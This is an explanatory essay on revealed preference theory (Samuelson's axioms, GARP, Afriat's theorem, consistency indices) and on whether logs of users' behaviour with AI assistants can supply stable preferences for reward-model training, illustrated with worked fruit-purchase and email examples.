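# Can logs of ordinary user behavior reveal stable preferences for training AI systems?

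## Revealed preference and what an assistant's log records

Revealed preference is the inference that a person who chose one option when another was available ranks the chosen one at least as high. Economists devised it to infer shoppers' tastes, which they could not observe, from their purchases. Developers of AI assistants now make much the same inference when they train new models on interaction logs, which are records of users' prompts, the system's responses and what the users did next. The practice assumes that logged behavior expresses stable preferences, rankings that stay the same over time and across changes of context that should not matter.

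In a short invented log, a user asks an assistant for an email telling a landlord that the boiler has broken. The assistant writes four paragraphs. The user deletes the middle two, copies the rest, and a few minutes later asks for an email to a plumber, "shorter this time".

The user spent some seconds cutting a finished email, so on that day, for that landlord, the user preferred the trimmed version to the full one by enough to justify the work. Much less follows about emails in general. The deleted paragraphs may have been too long, but they may also have contained a wrong date, or a legal threat that the user thought rude. "Shorter this time" suggests that length was the reason, though the user may want shorter emails only when writing to plumbers. We can't tell how the user would have ranked a blunt two-line email, because the assistant never offered one.

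### Samuelson's proposal

By the 1930s, economists had been moving away for decades from the idea that they could measure satisfaction. Vilfredo Pareto had argued that they had no accurate way to measure pleasure and should make do with rankings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006). Paul Samuelson thought economists had not gone far enough. In a 1938 paper, he pointed out that those who no longer claimed to know utility by introspection had no better grounds for claiming to know that way the rates at which a person would trade one good for another. He proposed to "start anew" and define preference through choice. According to Econlib, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left them better off.

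Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on six apples and two pears. Later, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the shopper spends $14 on three apples and eight pears. The old basket would also have cost $14 at the new prices. The shopper could have bought it again but didn't, so the shopper ranks the new basket at least as high as the old one and is at least as well off as before.

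This inference can be checked against Samuelson's weak axiom. If a shopper's choices reveal a preference for one basket over another, no other choice should reveal the reverse (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). The apple buyer's choices satisfy the axiom. The new basket would have cost $19 at the old prices, more than the shopper spent, so the earlier purchase doesn't reveal a preference for the old basket over the new one.

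Inferring preferences from choices requires knowing the menu, meaning the options a person could have chosen on one occasion. An economist can work out the menu from prices and a budget. An assistant's user typically sees one response at a time, so the menu is much harder to reconstruct.

Economists still use Samuelson's technique, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few of them followed him in trying to do without mental states. Some, such as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, still hold that standard economics does not deal with mental processes at all. Critics such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman reply that a choice depends on what the chooser believes as well as what the chooser wants. This objection is stronger for choices about an assistant's output than for choices about apples. A programmer who accepts a suggested function usually believes it works. If the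 function has a bug, the programmer did not get the working code they wanted, and a developer who treats the acceptance as approval will reward the bug.

### What developers collect, and why

Asking people for their preferences is slow and expensive, and users seldom volunteer them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier research suggesting that frequent rating requests can make users less satisfied. Behavior is more plentiful and comes from people doing real tasks. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) makes this case for edits, which users of writing and coding assistants produce anyway, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) makes it for ordinary conversation.

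The company behind the AI code editor Cursor has a further reason to train on real use: it removes the need to simulate the user. Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues observe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

Explicit feedback is anything the user means as a judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of five or a choice between two responses. Implicit feedback is evidence about a response taken from behavior the user did not intend as a rating. Most of what a log contains is implicit feedback, and nearly every logged event has more than one plausible explanation.

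| Event | A developer's likely reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | It was right | The user did not read it closely, or planned to fix it later |
| Editing a response | The edited text is better | The user added facts the assistant could not have known |
| Regenerating (requesting another response to the same prompt) | The response was poor | The user wanted several versions to pick from |
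| Rephrasing the request | The response missed the point | The user noticed that the prompt was unclear |
| Copying text | It was useful | The user wanted to check it elsewhere |
| Returning another day | The assistant is worth using | Habit, or an employer's instructions |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user had what they came for |

Acceptance is the simplest event to count, and Cursor reports an accept rate for Tab, its model for suggesting code as the user types. Follow-up messages are harder to interpret but contain more information. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and asks for only a yes or a no. The model replies with a full sentence, and the user repeats the instruction with some irritation. The user was not trying to rate the reply, but the complaint shows what was wrong with it more precisely than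 a thumbs-down could.

To measure how common such messages are, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user turn after the opening prompt in 109 conversations from two public collections. They looked for praise and for four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for missing information. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the user messages contained feedback, very little of it praise. With the researchers' best prompt, the language model GPT-4o-mini put these turns in the right one of six categories only about half the time. Even praise needs interpretation, because Liu and colleagues found users congratulating a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

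The largest gap between explicit and implicit feedback appears in logs from a Chinese assistant. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions for signs of dissatisfaction and found 65 clicks on the dislike button. They also found 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrasings, 756 cases of skimming, 199 complaints and 187 dismissals. Repeated requests outnumbered dislikes by about 160 to 1, which makes them a tempting source of training data.

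Treating a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction deserves some suspicion. Hong and colleagues detected repeats by comparing the wording of consecutive requests and having a language model check the matches. But the assistant also handles role-play and casual chat, where a user might repeat a prompt to enjoy another version. Their rule for skimming has a similar weakness. It flags a turn when the next message arrives within 30 seconds and in under 0.15 seconds per character of the response. For any response longer than 200 characters, only the 30-second limit matters, so the rule can't distinguish a user who found the answer in the first line from one who gave up in disgust. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity for sharing, which they say can mean satisfaction or an intention to complain.

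Implicit feedback can still provide information about preferences that the text of the responses lacks. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, by webcam, the gaze of paid volunteers who compared pairs of responses and said which they preferred. Models that saw only the text predicted the stated preference about 55% of the time, little better than a coin flip. Adding features from the mouse and gaze recordings raised accuracy to 64%, which still left more than a third of the predictions wrong.

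### From feedback to a trained assistant

To improve an assistant using feedback, developers usually train a reward model to score responses as people would. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first train a language model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of its responses and fit the reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for straying far from its original behavior, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text.

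Logs can supply the comparisons. The landlord email yields one directly, with the trimmed version as winner and the full version as loser. Developers can also turn behavior into rewards without collecting pairs. Jackson and colleagues release a version of Composer, Cursor's coding model, convert users' reactions into rewards, update the model and release it again, as often as every five hours. They measure, among other things, whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

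To fit a reward model to comparisons, developers need a rule connecting scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the trimmed email scores 2 and the full email scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Fitting reverses this calculation. If people preferred the trimmed email in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted scores will be about 1 apart. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

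If a third email, written as bullet points, scores 0, the formula predicts that the full email will beat it 73% of the time and that the trimmed email, 2 points ahead of it, will beat it 88% of the time. Once the percentages for two of the three pairs are known, the formula determines the third. Rawat notes that this is stricter than what economists require with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out certain cycles in choices but doesn't constrain the percentages. In the standard setup, the score also depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the date, the screen layout, or what the user thought of the choice a week later.

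### Four meanings of "stable"

Someone who says that logs reveal stable preferences may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The most modest assumption is that a user's choices are consistent with each other, so that a single ranking fits them all. Suppose a user keeps the trimmed email over the full one, the full one over the bullet points, and the bullet points over the trimmed one. No ranking fits those choices. No set of scores could reproduce them either, because the trimmed email would have to score both higher and lower than the bullet points.

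A choice also doesn't show that a preference is stable over time. In 1956, the economist Murray Rothbard wrote of "demonstrated" preference to avoid suggesting that a choice reveals a standing one. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) likewise holds that a choice shows what the person preferred in that act, and that revealed preference theory adds the assumption that the ranking persists from one observation to the next. People have good reasons to change their preferences. Someone learning to program may want every line explained in March and find the explanations tiresome by June. A model trained on the March logs would then serve that user badly in June.

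Preferences may also be stable over months and still change with context. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, discuss a chooser who goes down a list and takes the first satisfactory item. As long as the items always come in the same order, an observer could explain every choice with one ranking. Reversing the list changes the choices, although the options are the same. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them. If that is true of assistant users, a log from one interface may be a poor guide to what they would choose in another.

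A user may also make choices that they don't endorse on reflection. Rubinstein and Salant distinguish the preferences that describe a person's behavior from the mental preferences that reflect the person's well-being. Their extreme example is a person who, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks whatever makes them least happy. The behavior is perfectly consistent, but an observer would infer the reverse of the person's mental preferences. Milder cases are easy to find among assistant users. For example, a student may copy the finished solution every evening and wish, the week before the exam, that the assistant had given hints.

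GARP directly tests only consistency. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that a set of purchases satisfies it exactly when some well-behaved utility function, a numerical ranking in which more is better, could have produced them. A change of taste or layout partway through the data can cause a failure, but the failure alone doesn't identify the cause. Either change can also go undetected if the menus never bring the old and new rankings into conflict. The test doesn't measure whether people endorse their choices, so the student who copies the solution every evening could pass it.

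## How consistency tests work

Ruth buys fruit twice, at the same two sets of prices as the apple buyer whose choices satisfied Samuelson's weak axiom. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, she buys two apples and four pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, she buys four apples and two pears. Each time she spends $10, though the other basket would have cost $8. She buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive, and no single ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both purchases.

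It is much harder to see whether a single ranking explains two hundred purchases than whether it explains two. Economists have therefore worked out what pattern purchases must follow if one ranking explains them all, how to check for that pattern by computer, and how to measure how far the purchases depart from it.

### What a purchase reveals

A purchase directly reveals a preference for the chosen basket over every other basket that cost no more at the time. If the other basket cost less, the preference is strict. When Ruth paid $10 for her first purchase (the pear basket), she could have bought her second (the apple basket) for $8 and one more pear with the other $2. She turned down that larger basket, so if she prefers more fruit to less, she must rank the pear basket strictly above the apple basket. By the same reasoning, her second purchase reveals a strict preference for the apple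 basket over the pear basket.

In symbols, $p^t$ stands for the prices on occasion $t$, $x^t$ for the basket the person bought then, and $p^t \cdot x^s$ for what basket $x^s$ would have cost at those prices. The letter $R$ marks a directly revealed preference and $P$ a strict one:

$$x^t \, R \, x^s \ \text{ if } \ p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s, \qquad x^t \, P \, x^s \ \text{ if } \ p^t \cdot x^t > p^t \cdot x^s$$

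We can also infer preferences indirectly, through a chain of choices. Suppose another shopper has $2 a week for fruit and spends it all on one kilo of one kind.

| Week | Apples, per kilo | Pears, per kilo | Plums, per kilo | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Apples |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | Pears |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | Plums |

In week 1 the shopper chose apples over cheaper pears, and in week 2 pears over cheaper plums. Together these purchases indirectly reveal a preference for apples over plums, although the shopper could not compare them directly in week 1 because a kilo of plums was too expensive. In week 3 the shopper chose plums over cheaper apples, which reveals the opposite preference. No ranking fits all three purchases, even though any two of them are consistent with each other.

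### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Samuelson's weak axiom covers only contradictions between pairs of purchases. Ruth's choices violate it, but the plum buyer's don't. With only two goods, the weak axiom and GARP rule out the same data, as Dziewulski and colleagues report. With three or more goods, a chain of purchases can expose an inconsistency that no pair shows. Whether this can happen in a particular data set depends on the prices, and *Transitivity of preferences* gives a condition for when it can, checked on three price lists at a time.

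The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) rules out chains as well as pairs. No sequence of revealed preferences among distinct baskets may lead back to where it started. GARP also covers chains, but it makes an allowance for ties. A cycle violates GARP only if at least one step is strict, so GARP forbids any sequence of purchases in which

$$x^{1} \, R \, x^{2} \, R \, \cdots \, R \, x^{K} \quad \text{and} \quad x^{K} \, P \, x^{1}$$

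Data can fail SARP but still satisfy GARP. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 for two weeks. A shopper buys two apples and four pears in the first week, then four apples and three pears in the second, spending $10 each time. Each purchase reveals a preference over the other, so SARP fails. GARP holds because the shopper may like the two baskets equally. Any data that satisfy SARP also satisfy the weak axiom and GARP, as Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma point out in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*.

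The strict step assumes that leftover money is worth something. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which it isn't. A shopper buys one unit of a $3 good when the alternative costs $2, then buys the alternative when the prices swap. These choices violate GARP, as Ruth's did. But if the goods come only in whole units, the dollar saved by choosing the cheaper one would have bought nothing, and someone who likes the two goods equally could sensibly have made both purchases. The objection no longer holds if the shopper could have spent the dollar on something divisible. It doesn't apply to Ruth either way, because her spare $2 would have bought a whole pear.

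### Afriat's theorem

Finding a cycle proves that no sensible ranking fits. The absence of a cycle might seem to prove much less, since a cleverer test could still turn up an inconsistency that GARP had missed. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that no such test exists. For any finite set of purchases, the following statements are either all true or all false:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
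2. There are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function ranks each purchased basket at least as high as every other basket the person could have afforded at the time.

A utility function is strictly increasing if more is always better. Roughly speaking, it is concave if each additional unit adds no more value than the one before.

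In the inequalities, $u^t$ is the value of the basket bought on occasion $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. The last term is the extra money that basket $x^s$ would have required. Under each inequality, the value of one basket therefore can't exceed the value of the basket the person bought instead plus the value of the difference in cost.

For Ruth, the difference in cost is minus $2 both times. If the pear basket has value $u^1$ and the apple basket $u^2$, the inequalities become

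$$u^2 \le u^1 - 2\lambda^1 \quad \text{and} \quad u^1 \le u^2 - 2\lambda^2$$

Since both $\lambda$s are positive, each basket's utility would have to be lower than the other's. That is impossible, so no well-behaved utility function explains her purchases.

The apple buyer, who chose six apples and two pears and later three apples and eight pears, passes the test. The later basket cost $9 more than the earlier one at the first prices and the same at the second. The inequalities are therefore $u^2 \le u^1 + 9\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2$. Both hold, for example, when $u^1 = 0$, $u^2 = 5$ and both $\lambda$s equal 1.

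Afriat's proof turns such numbers into a utility function. Every purchase puts a cap on the value of any basket, including baskets the shopper never bought, and the function takes the lowest cap. For $a$ apples and $b$ pears, these numbers give

$$U(a,b) = \min\{\,a + 2b - 10,\ \ 2a + b - 9\,\}$$

The first basket scores 0. Any basket that cost at most 10 dollars at the first prices has $a + 2b$ no greater than 10, so it can't score above 0. The second basket scores 5, and by the same argument, no basket the shopper could have afforded at the second prices scores higher.

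The theorem is an "if and only if" result. The "only if" direction makes a failure conclusive, because a strictly increasing utility function that fit a cycle with a strict step would have to assign some basket a value higher than its own. The "if" direction makes a pass conclusive in a limited sense, because once data pass, no further test of the same data can reject utility maximization. Andrews stresses this point in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes testing language models' own choices this way. Passing the weak axiom is not conclusive in this sense, since the plum buyer passes it even though no utility function fits the purchases.

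With finite data, assuming that a person's utility function is continuous and concave does not make the test stricter. If the purchases fit any utility function in which some small change could always improve a basket, they also fit one that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. The test does need the assumption that improvement is always possible. Without it, any set of purchases could come from a person who was indifferent between all baskets, so no data could fail the test.

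### Running the test

To check GARP by computer, an analyst builds a graph with one node for each purchase. An arrow runs from purchase $t$ to purchase $s$ if, at purchase $t$, basket $x^s$ would have cost no more than the person spent. Ruth's graph has two nodes, with an arrow in each direction between them.

The test then finds the transitive closure, which adds an arrow from one node to another wherever a chain of arrows already connects them. Warshall's method does this one node at a time. For each node $k$, it adds an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if arrows run from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. The plum buyer's graph starts with arrows from week 1 to week 2, from week 2 to week 3, and from week 3 to week 1. When $k$ is week 2, the method adds an arrow from week 1 to week 3, which represents the indirect preference for apples over plums.

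Finally, the analyst looks for a pair of purchases where the closure has an arrow from $i$ to $j$ and basket $x^i$ would have cost strictly less on occasion $j$ than the person spent then. GARP holds if there is no such pair. It fails here because the closure has an arrow from week 1 to week 3, and in week 3 the shopper paid $2 for plums when apples cost $1.

Warshall's method checks every pair of purchases against every possible intermediate purchase, so its running time grows with the cube of the number of purchases. This is far faster than listing every possible cycle. For 26 purchases, the cube is 17,576, while *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) gives the number of possible cycles as about $4.4 \times 10^{25}$.

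Talla Nobibon and colleagues found a faster test that doesn't compute the closure. It sorts the purchases into groups in which every purchase can be reached from every other by following the arrows, then checks whether any arrow inside a group is strict. Its running time grows with the square of the number of purchases, so for a thousand purchases it needs on the order of a million steps instead of a billion.

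An analyst can also try to solve Afriat's inequalities directly. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats this as a linear program, a standard type of problem with good solvers. With $N$ purchases there are about $N^2$ inequalities and $2N$ unknowns. He uses the method to test whether a radar's responses fit a consistent objective and to infer what that objective might be. Solving the inequalities takes more computation, but when the data pass, it also produces the numbers for a utility function.

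### How large is the failure?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase among hundreds is enough to make a set of choices fail. Economists have therefore devised indices that measure how far a set of choices departs from consistency. Ruth's two purchases show how the four best-known indices differ.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed, loosens the definition of revealed preference. It counts only baskets that cost at most some fraction $e$ of what the person spent, rather than every basket that cost no more than the full amount. The CCEI is the highest value of $e$ at which the person's choices satisfy GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values). For Ruth, the other basket always cost 80% of what she spent. If $e$ is 0.9, the cutoff is $9, so both preferences are still strict and still contradict each other. If $e$ is 0.8, the cutoff is $8 and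 both comparisons become ties. GARP allows a cycle made only of ties, so her CCEI is 0.8.

This score can be interpreted as a measure of waste. According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024), GARP exactly characterizes both people who spend as little as possible to reach their level of satisfaction and people who get the most satisfaction from a budget. A utility function can explain Ruth's purchases if we let her waste up to a fifth of her money each time. Dziewulski and colleagues describe another interpretation, in which people can't tell similar baskets apart. Someone who doesn't notice small differences in value may make inconsistent choices without being careless about money.

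The Houtman–Maks index is based on the number of purchases, not the money spent. It is the largest share of purchases that could all have come from one ranking. Dropping either of Ruth's two purchases leaves one, which is consistent on its own, so her index is one out of two, or 0.5. *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (Houtman and Maks, 1985) presents a program that finds every smallest set of purchases whose removal makes the rest satisfy SARP. There can be several such sets, as there are for Ruth, and the index doesn't identify which purchase was the mistake.

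Finding the smallest set is also much harder than testing GARP. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, mention an earlier study in which 50 choices were too many for the available method. They handled more choices by converting the task into a well-studied operations research problem and solving it with standard software.

The money pump index is the profit a trader could make by exploiting the inconsistency, divided by the trader's sales. The trader buys the pear basket for $8 when pears are cheap and sells it to Ruth for $10, its price when she chose it. The trader does the same with the apple basket when apples are cheap. The profit is $4 on sales of $20, so the index is 0.2. Echenique and colleagues treat the trader as fictional and don't claim that anyone exploits shoppers this way. When a person's purchases contain many cycles, each cycle has its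 own index, and researchers usually report the mean or the median.

To calculate Dean and Martin's minimum cost index, an analyst finds the revealed preferences with the lowest total dollar weight that can be discarded to break every cycle, then divides that weight by total spending. Each of Ruth's preferences has a weight of $2, the difference between what she spent and what the other basket would have cost. Discarding one of them is enough, so her index is $2 out of $20, or 0.1. *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (2016) emphasizes that the index responds to both the number and the severity of violations.

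A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1 on the CCEI and the Houtman–Maks index, and 0 on the other two. For less consistent shoppers, the indices can give conflicting results. Dean and Martin's working paper compares two invented consumers, A and B, who each spend $10 twice. When both goods cost $2, A buys one unit of the first good and four of the second, while B buys two and three. When the first good costs $3 and the second $1, both buy three of the first and one of the second. The table gives their scores alongside Ruth's. The last row shows Ruth's scores if her second purchase were four apples and three pears, which would have cost exactly $10 at the first prices.

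| Purchases | CCEI | Houtman–Maks | Money pump | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Consumer A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Consumer B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ruth, with one more pear | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |

The Houtman–Maks index gives all of these shoppers the same score because it counts a one-dollar inconsistency the same as a hundred-dollar one. In the last row, Ruth's altered purchases still violate GARP, yet her CCEI is a perfect 1. This happens because her first purchase now reveals only a tie, and the slightest reduction in $e$ removes the tie and breaks the cycle. Andrews notes this defect and shows that it almost never arises if prices vary at random and people spend their whole budgets.

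The CCEI generally depends on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases for which the CCEI is 1, its best value, while the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 1, its worst value. Such extreme disagreement seems rare in practice, since Dean and Martin found that the indices they compared ranked real households in broadly similar order.

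### Menus without prices

The reasoning about cycles also applies to choices that don't involve money. Suppose a person chooses *a* from the menu {*a*, *b*}, *b* from {*b*, *c*}, and *c* from {*a*, *c*}. These choices reveal a preference for *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, which violates SARP. They don't violate the weak axiom, because no pair of options appears on more than one menu. The user whose choices among three versions of an email formed a cycle produced this pattern.

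The test is nearly the same as before, but the graph has a node for each option instead of each purchase. An arrow runs from the chosen option to every other option on its menu, so larger menus add more arrows per choice. For example, choosing *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*} reveals a preference for *a* over both *b* and *c*. PrefGraph, a software package for revealed preference tests, checks SARP on such menus with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm.

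Without prices, most of the indices that measure inconsistency can't be used unchanged. The CCEI and the money pump index have no meaning without a budget, and the minimum cost index needs some substitute for the dollar differences. The Houtman–Maks index still works. In this example it is two out of three, because dropping any one of the three choices breaks the cycle.

The more serious loss is that a choice from a plain menu doesn't show whether the person strictly preferred that option or was indifferent. Ruth's spare $2 showed that her preferences were strict, but someone who was indifferent among all three menu options could have produced the cycle by picking at random. SARP assumes that every choice reflects a strict preference. Marcel Richter's congruence axiom, from 1966, allows ties, but to test it, the analyst must know every option the person would have found acceptable, and a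 record of single choices doesn't contain that.

Dziewulski and colleagues describe a partial remedy for cases where everyone would agree that some options are better than others. Suppose *b′* is email *b* with a wrong date corrected. If a user picks *a* from a menu that includes *b′*, then *a* is at least as good to them as *b′*, which is better than *b*. The analyst can therefore infer a strict preference for *a* over *b*, even though *b* wasn't on the menu. A generalized version of GARP then applies, with agreed improvements replacing leftover money as the evidence of strict preference. The method is only as reliable as the agreement, so it can safely use corrected dates but probably not shortened paragraphs.

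### What a pass leaves open

Passing the test shows that a well-behaved utility function exists, but usually a great many do. For the apple buyer, setting $u^2$ to 5 was arbitrary. With $\lambda^1$ at 1, any value from 0 to 9 satisfies the inequalities. Setting it to 0 gives a different function:

$$V(a,b) = \min\{\,a + 2b - 10,\ \ 2a + b - 14\,\}$$

Both functions explain both purchases perfectly. But suppose a grocer wants to know whether this shopper prefers six apples and four pears to the three apples and eight pears from the second trip. Under $U$ the old basket scores higher, 5 to 4, but under $V$ the new one does, 2 to 0. The purchases don't show which basket the shopper prefers, because the new one was too expensive on both trips.

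The same ambiguity can affect baskets the person did buy. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that if purchases don't reveal, directly or through a chain, a preference for purchased basket A over purchased basket B, then some ranking that fits the data puts B above A. Krishnamurthy concludes that an analyst should estimate a set of possible utility functions, and that picking out a single one isn't useful. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model get a definite gap between any two scores, but the gap is definite partly because of the formula they assumed, not because the choices are consistent.

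The utility functions that fit the data also don't have to be sensible. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of someone betting on two equally likely outcomes, such as heads and tails, who buys a ticket that pays $1 on heads when the same money would have bought tickets paying $2 on tails. The tails bet is plainly better, but a single purchase can't violate GARP, and a utility function that puts enough weight on heads explains it. Dean and Martin note that menus with nothing in common are just as uninformative, since any choices from them would pass. The strength of the evidence from a pass therefore depends on the test's power, the probability that it would have detected inconsistency if the choices had been random.

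The utility function that GARP tests for is also "time invariant", in Houtman and Maks's words, so a change of taste can cause a failure. Ruth spent $8 of her $10 on pears on the first trip and $8 of her $10 on apples on the second. Perhaps she likes to spend four-fifths of her fruit money on a favorite, and her favorite changed between trips. In that case she got what she wanted both times, and the trader in the money pump story could not exploit her, because she would no longer pay $10 for the pear basket. Dean and Martin call households that fail the test "irrational" but describe the word as a linguistic shortcut, since a household whose preferences have shifted may be behaving sensibly.

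An analyst who suspects a change of taste can split the record at the likely date and test each part separately. If both parts pass and the whole fails, a change is a natural explanation, but not the only one, because shorter records pass more easily. Ruth's record, for example, would split into two single purchases, and a single purchase cannot fail the test.

The apple buyer's purchases show how a change of taste can go undetected. The shopper switched mostly to pears in the same week that pears became cheaper than apples. A fixed utility function explains the switch, but the shopper might also have grown tired of apples that week. The same purchases would satisfy GARP in either case.

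## Turning a log into choices that can be tested

A supermarket receipt records what a shopper bought and what it cost, and a loyalty card number links it to the shopper's other receipts. An economist can run a GARP test with only these records and the store's price list.

To test an assistant's user in the same way, a researcher needs to know who made each choice, what they chose, and what else they could have chosen. The comparisons also have to overlap, or no cycle can form.

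### Who chose, and from what menu

A ranking describes one person's preferences, so the researcher has to link that person's choices across many conversations. Companies whose users have accounts can often do this. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time and found that their habits changed very little. This doesn't prove that their preferences were stable, since someone may ask for a table every week only because the first one was adequate. But the study does show that at least one company has the identifiers needed to link a person's choices.

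Public logs contain much less information about each user. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathers 142,808 conversations that people shared from five assistants, but gives the number of users for only one of the five. It lists 210,479 users and a million conversations for LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older public collection, which is an average of fewer than five conversations per user. Even when a log identifies accounts, an account may not correspond to one person. If a couple share an account, and one likes short answers while the other likes long ones, their log can look inconsistent even though each of them is consistent.

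The menu is a harder problem, because a user who sees only one response cannot choose any of the others the model could have written.

The menu could instead consist of the actions that were really available to the user: keeping the email, editing it, asking for another or leaving. A user who keeps Monday's email and edits Tuesday's would then violate the weak axiom, because the menu was the same on both days but the choices reveal opposite preferences between keeping and editing. Yet the user may simply have received a good email on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday.

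The researcher can avoid this false alarm by describing the options more precisely, as "keep Monday's email" and "keep Tuesday's email". But this also makes it impossible to find a real contradiction, because Monday's email never comes up again.

A few events do let us compare two known texts. If a user regenerates a response, can still see the first version, and copies one of the two, the log contains both options and the user's choice. An edit also yields a pair, as it did for the landlord email, but a decision not to edit is weaker evidence because it shows only that the user thought of no improvement worth the effort.

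### Costs that might stand in for prices

Most assistants don't charge by the answer, so their logs contain no prices for testing GARP or calculating the CCEI. Effort can partly substitute for prices, since the seconds spent trimming the landlord email are evidence of a strict preference, much as Ruth's spare $2 was. But nobody knows how much the user valued those seconds, and the value of a second differs between fast and slow typists.

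Waiting time looks easier to measure, but it reveals what a user will give up for a better response only if the user decides beforehand whether to wait, for example by selecting a slower "thinking" mode. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), from the data-labeling company Scale AI, describes side-by-side comparisons inside ordinary chats, where users had already waited when they picked a winner. They favored responses that had taken longer to load, even after the company adjusted for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects that people took slowness as a sign of careful thought, but says that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

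Message limits come closest to a budget. Suppose a subscription includes 100 credits a week. A quick answer uses 1 credit and a research report uses 10, until the company changes the rates to 2 and 5. A researcher could apply GARP to how many of each a subscriber used before and after the change. The result would be about how much the subscriber valued reports relative to quick answers. A developer training a model on logs wants to know which of two reports the subscriber would rather read, and the test would not show that.

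Without usable prices, the natural test is SARP on menus.

### When nothing recurs

Suppose a user called Omar makes three requests in a week. Each time he asks for a second version, sees both, and keeps one.

| Day | Request | Omar kept | Omar rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Email to a landlord | A short, direct email | A long, cautious email |
| Tuesday | Summary of a lease | A long, direct summary | A bulleted, cautious summary |
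| Thursday | Plan for moving day | A bulleted, direct plan | A short, cautious plan |

This log is unusually good because the menus are known. If the options are the six texts themselves, the graph has six nodes and three arrows, and no two arrows share a node. Omar passes SARP, but he would have passed with any of the eight possible sets of choices, even if he had flipped a coin each time. The test therefore has no power.

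Real logs are mostly like this. Users rarely need the same email twice, and an assistant given the same request twice will usually write something different. Ten thousand such choices would satisfy SARP automatically, just as Omar's three do.

Some recurrence isn't always enough either. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences between long answers to questions, points out that if answer B beats both A and C on the same question, the comparison between A and C no longer matters. B comes first whichever of them wins, so no cycle can form. A cycle forms only when each of the three answers wins one comparison and loses one.

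### Grouping responses by their attributes

An obvious remedy is to sort responses into types instead of treating each text as a separate option. Sorted by format, Omar's choices reveal a preference for short over long on Monday, long over bulleted on Tuesday, and bulleted over short on Thursday. He now fails SARP because these preferences form a cycle.

Omar isn't necessarily inconsistent. He could sensibly want short emails and bulleted plans, or he may not care about format at all. In all three cases Omar kept the direct version and rejected the cautious one, so he passes if the researcher sorts by tone. If the researcher sorts by both format and tone, Omar again passes automatically, because there are six types and none appears twice.

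Omar's behavior hasn't changed, only the researcher's labels for it. A test of formats is fair only if the responses are alike in everything else that matters to him, including tone, accuracy and the task. There is little reason to expect this of responses in ordinary logs. A model that writes a longer answer often adds caveats and examples too, and a user may have kept the answer for one of those.

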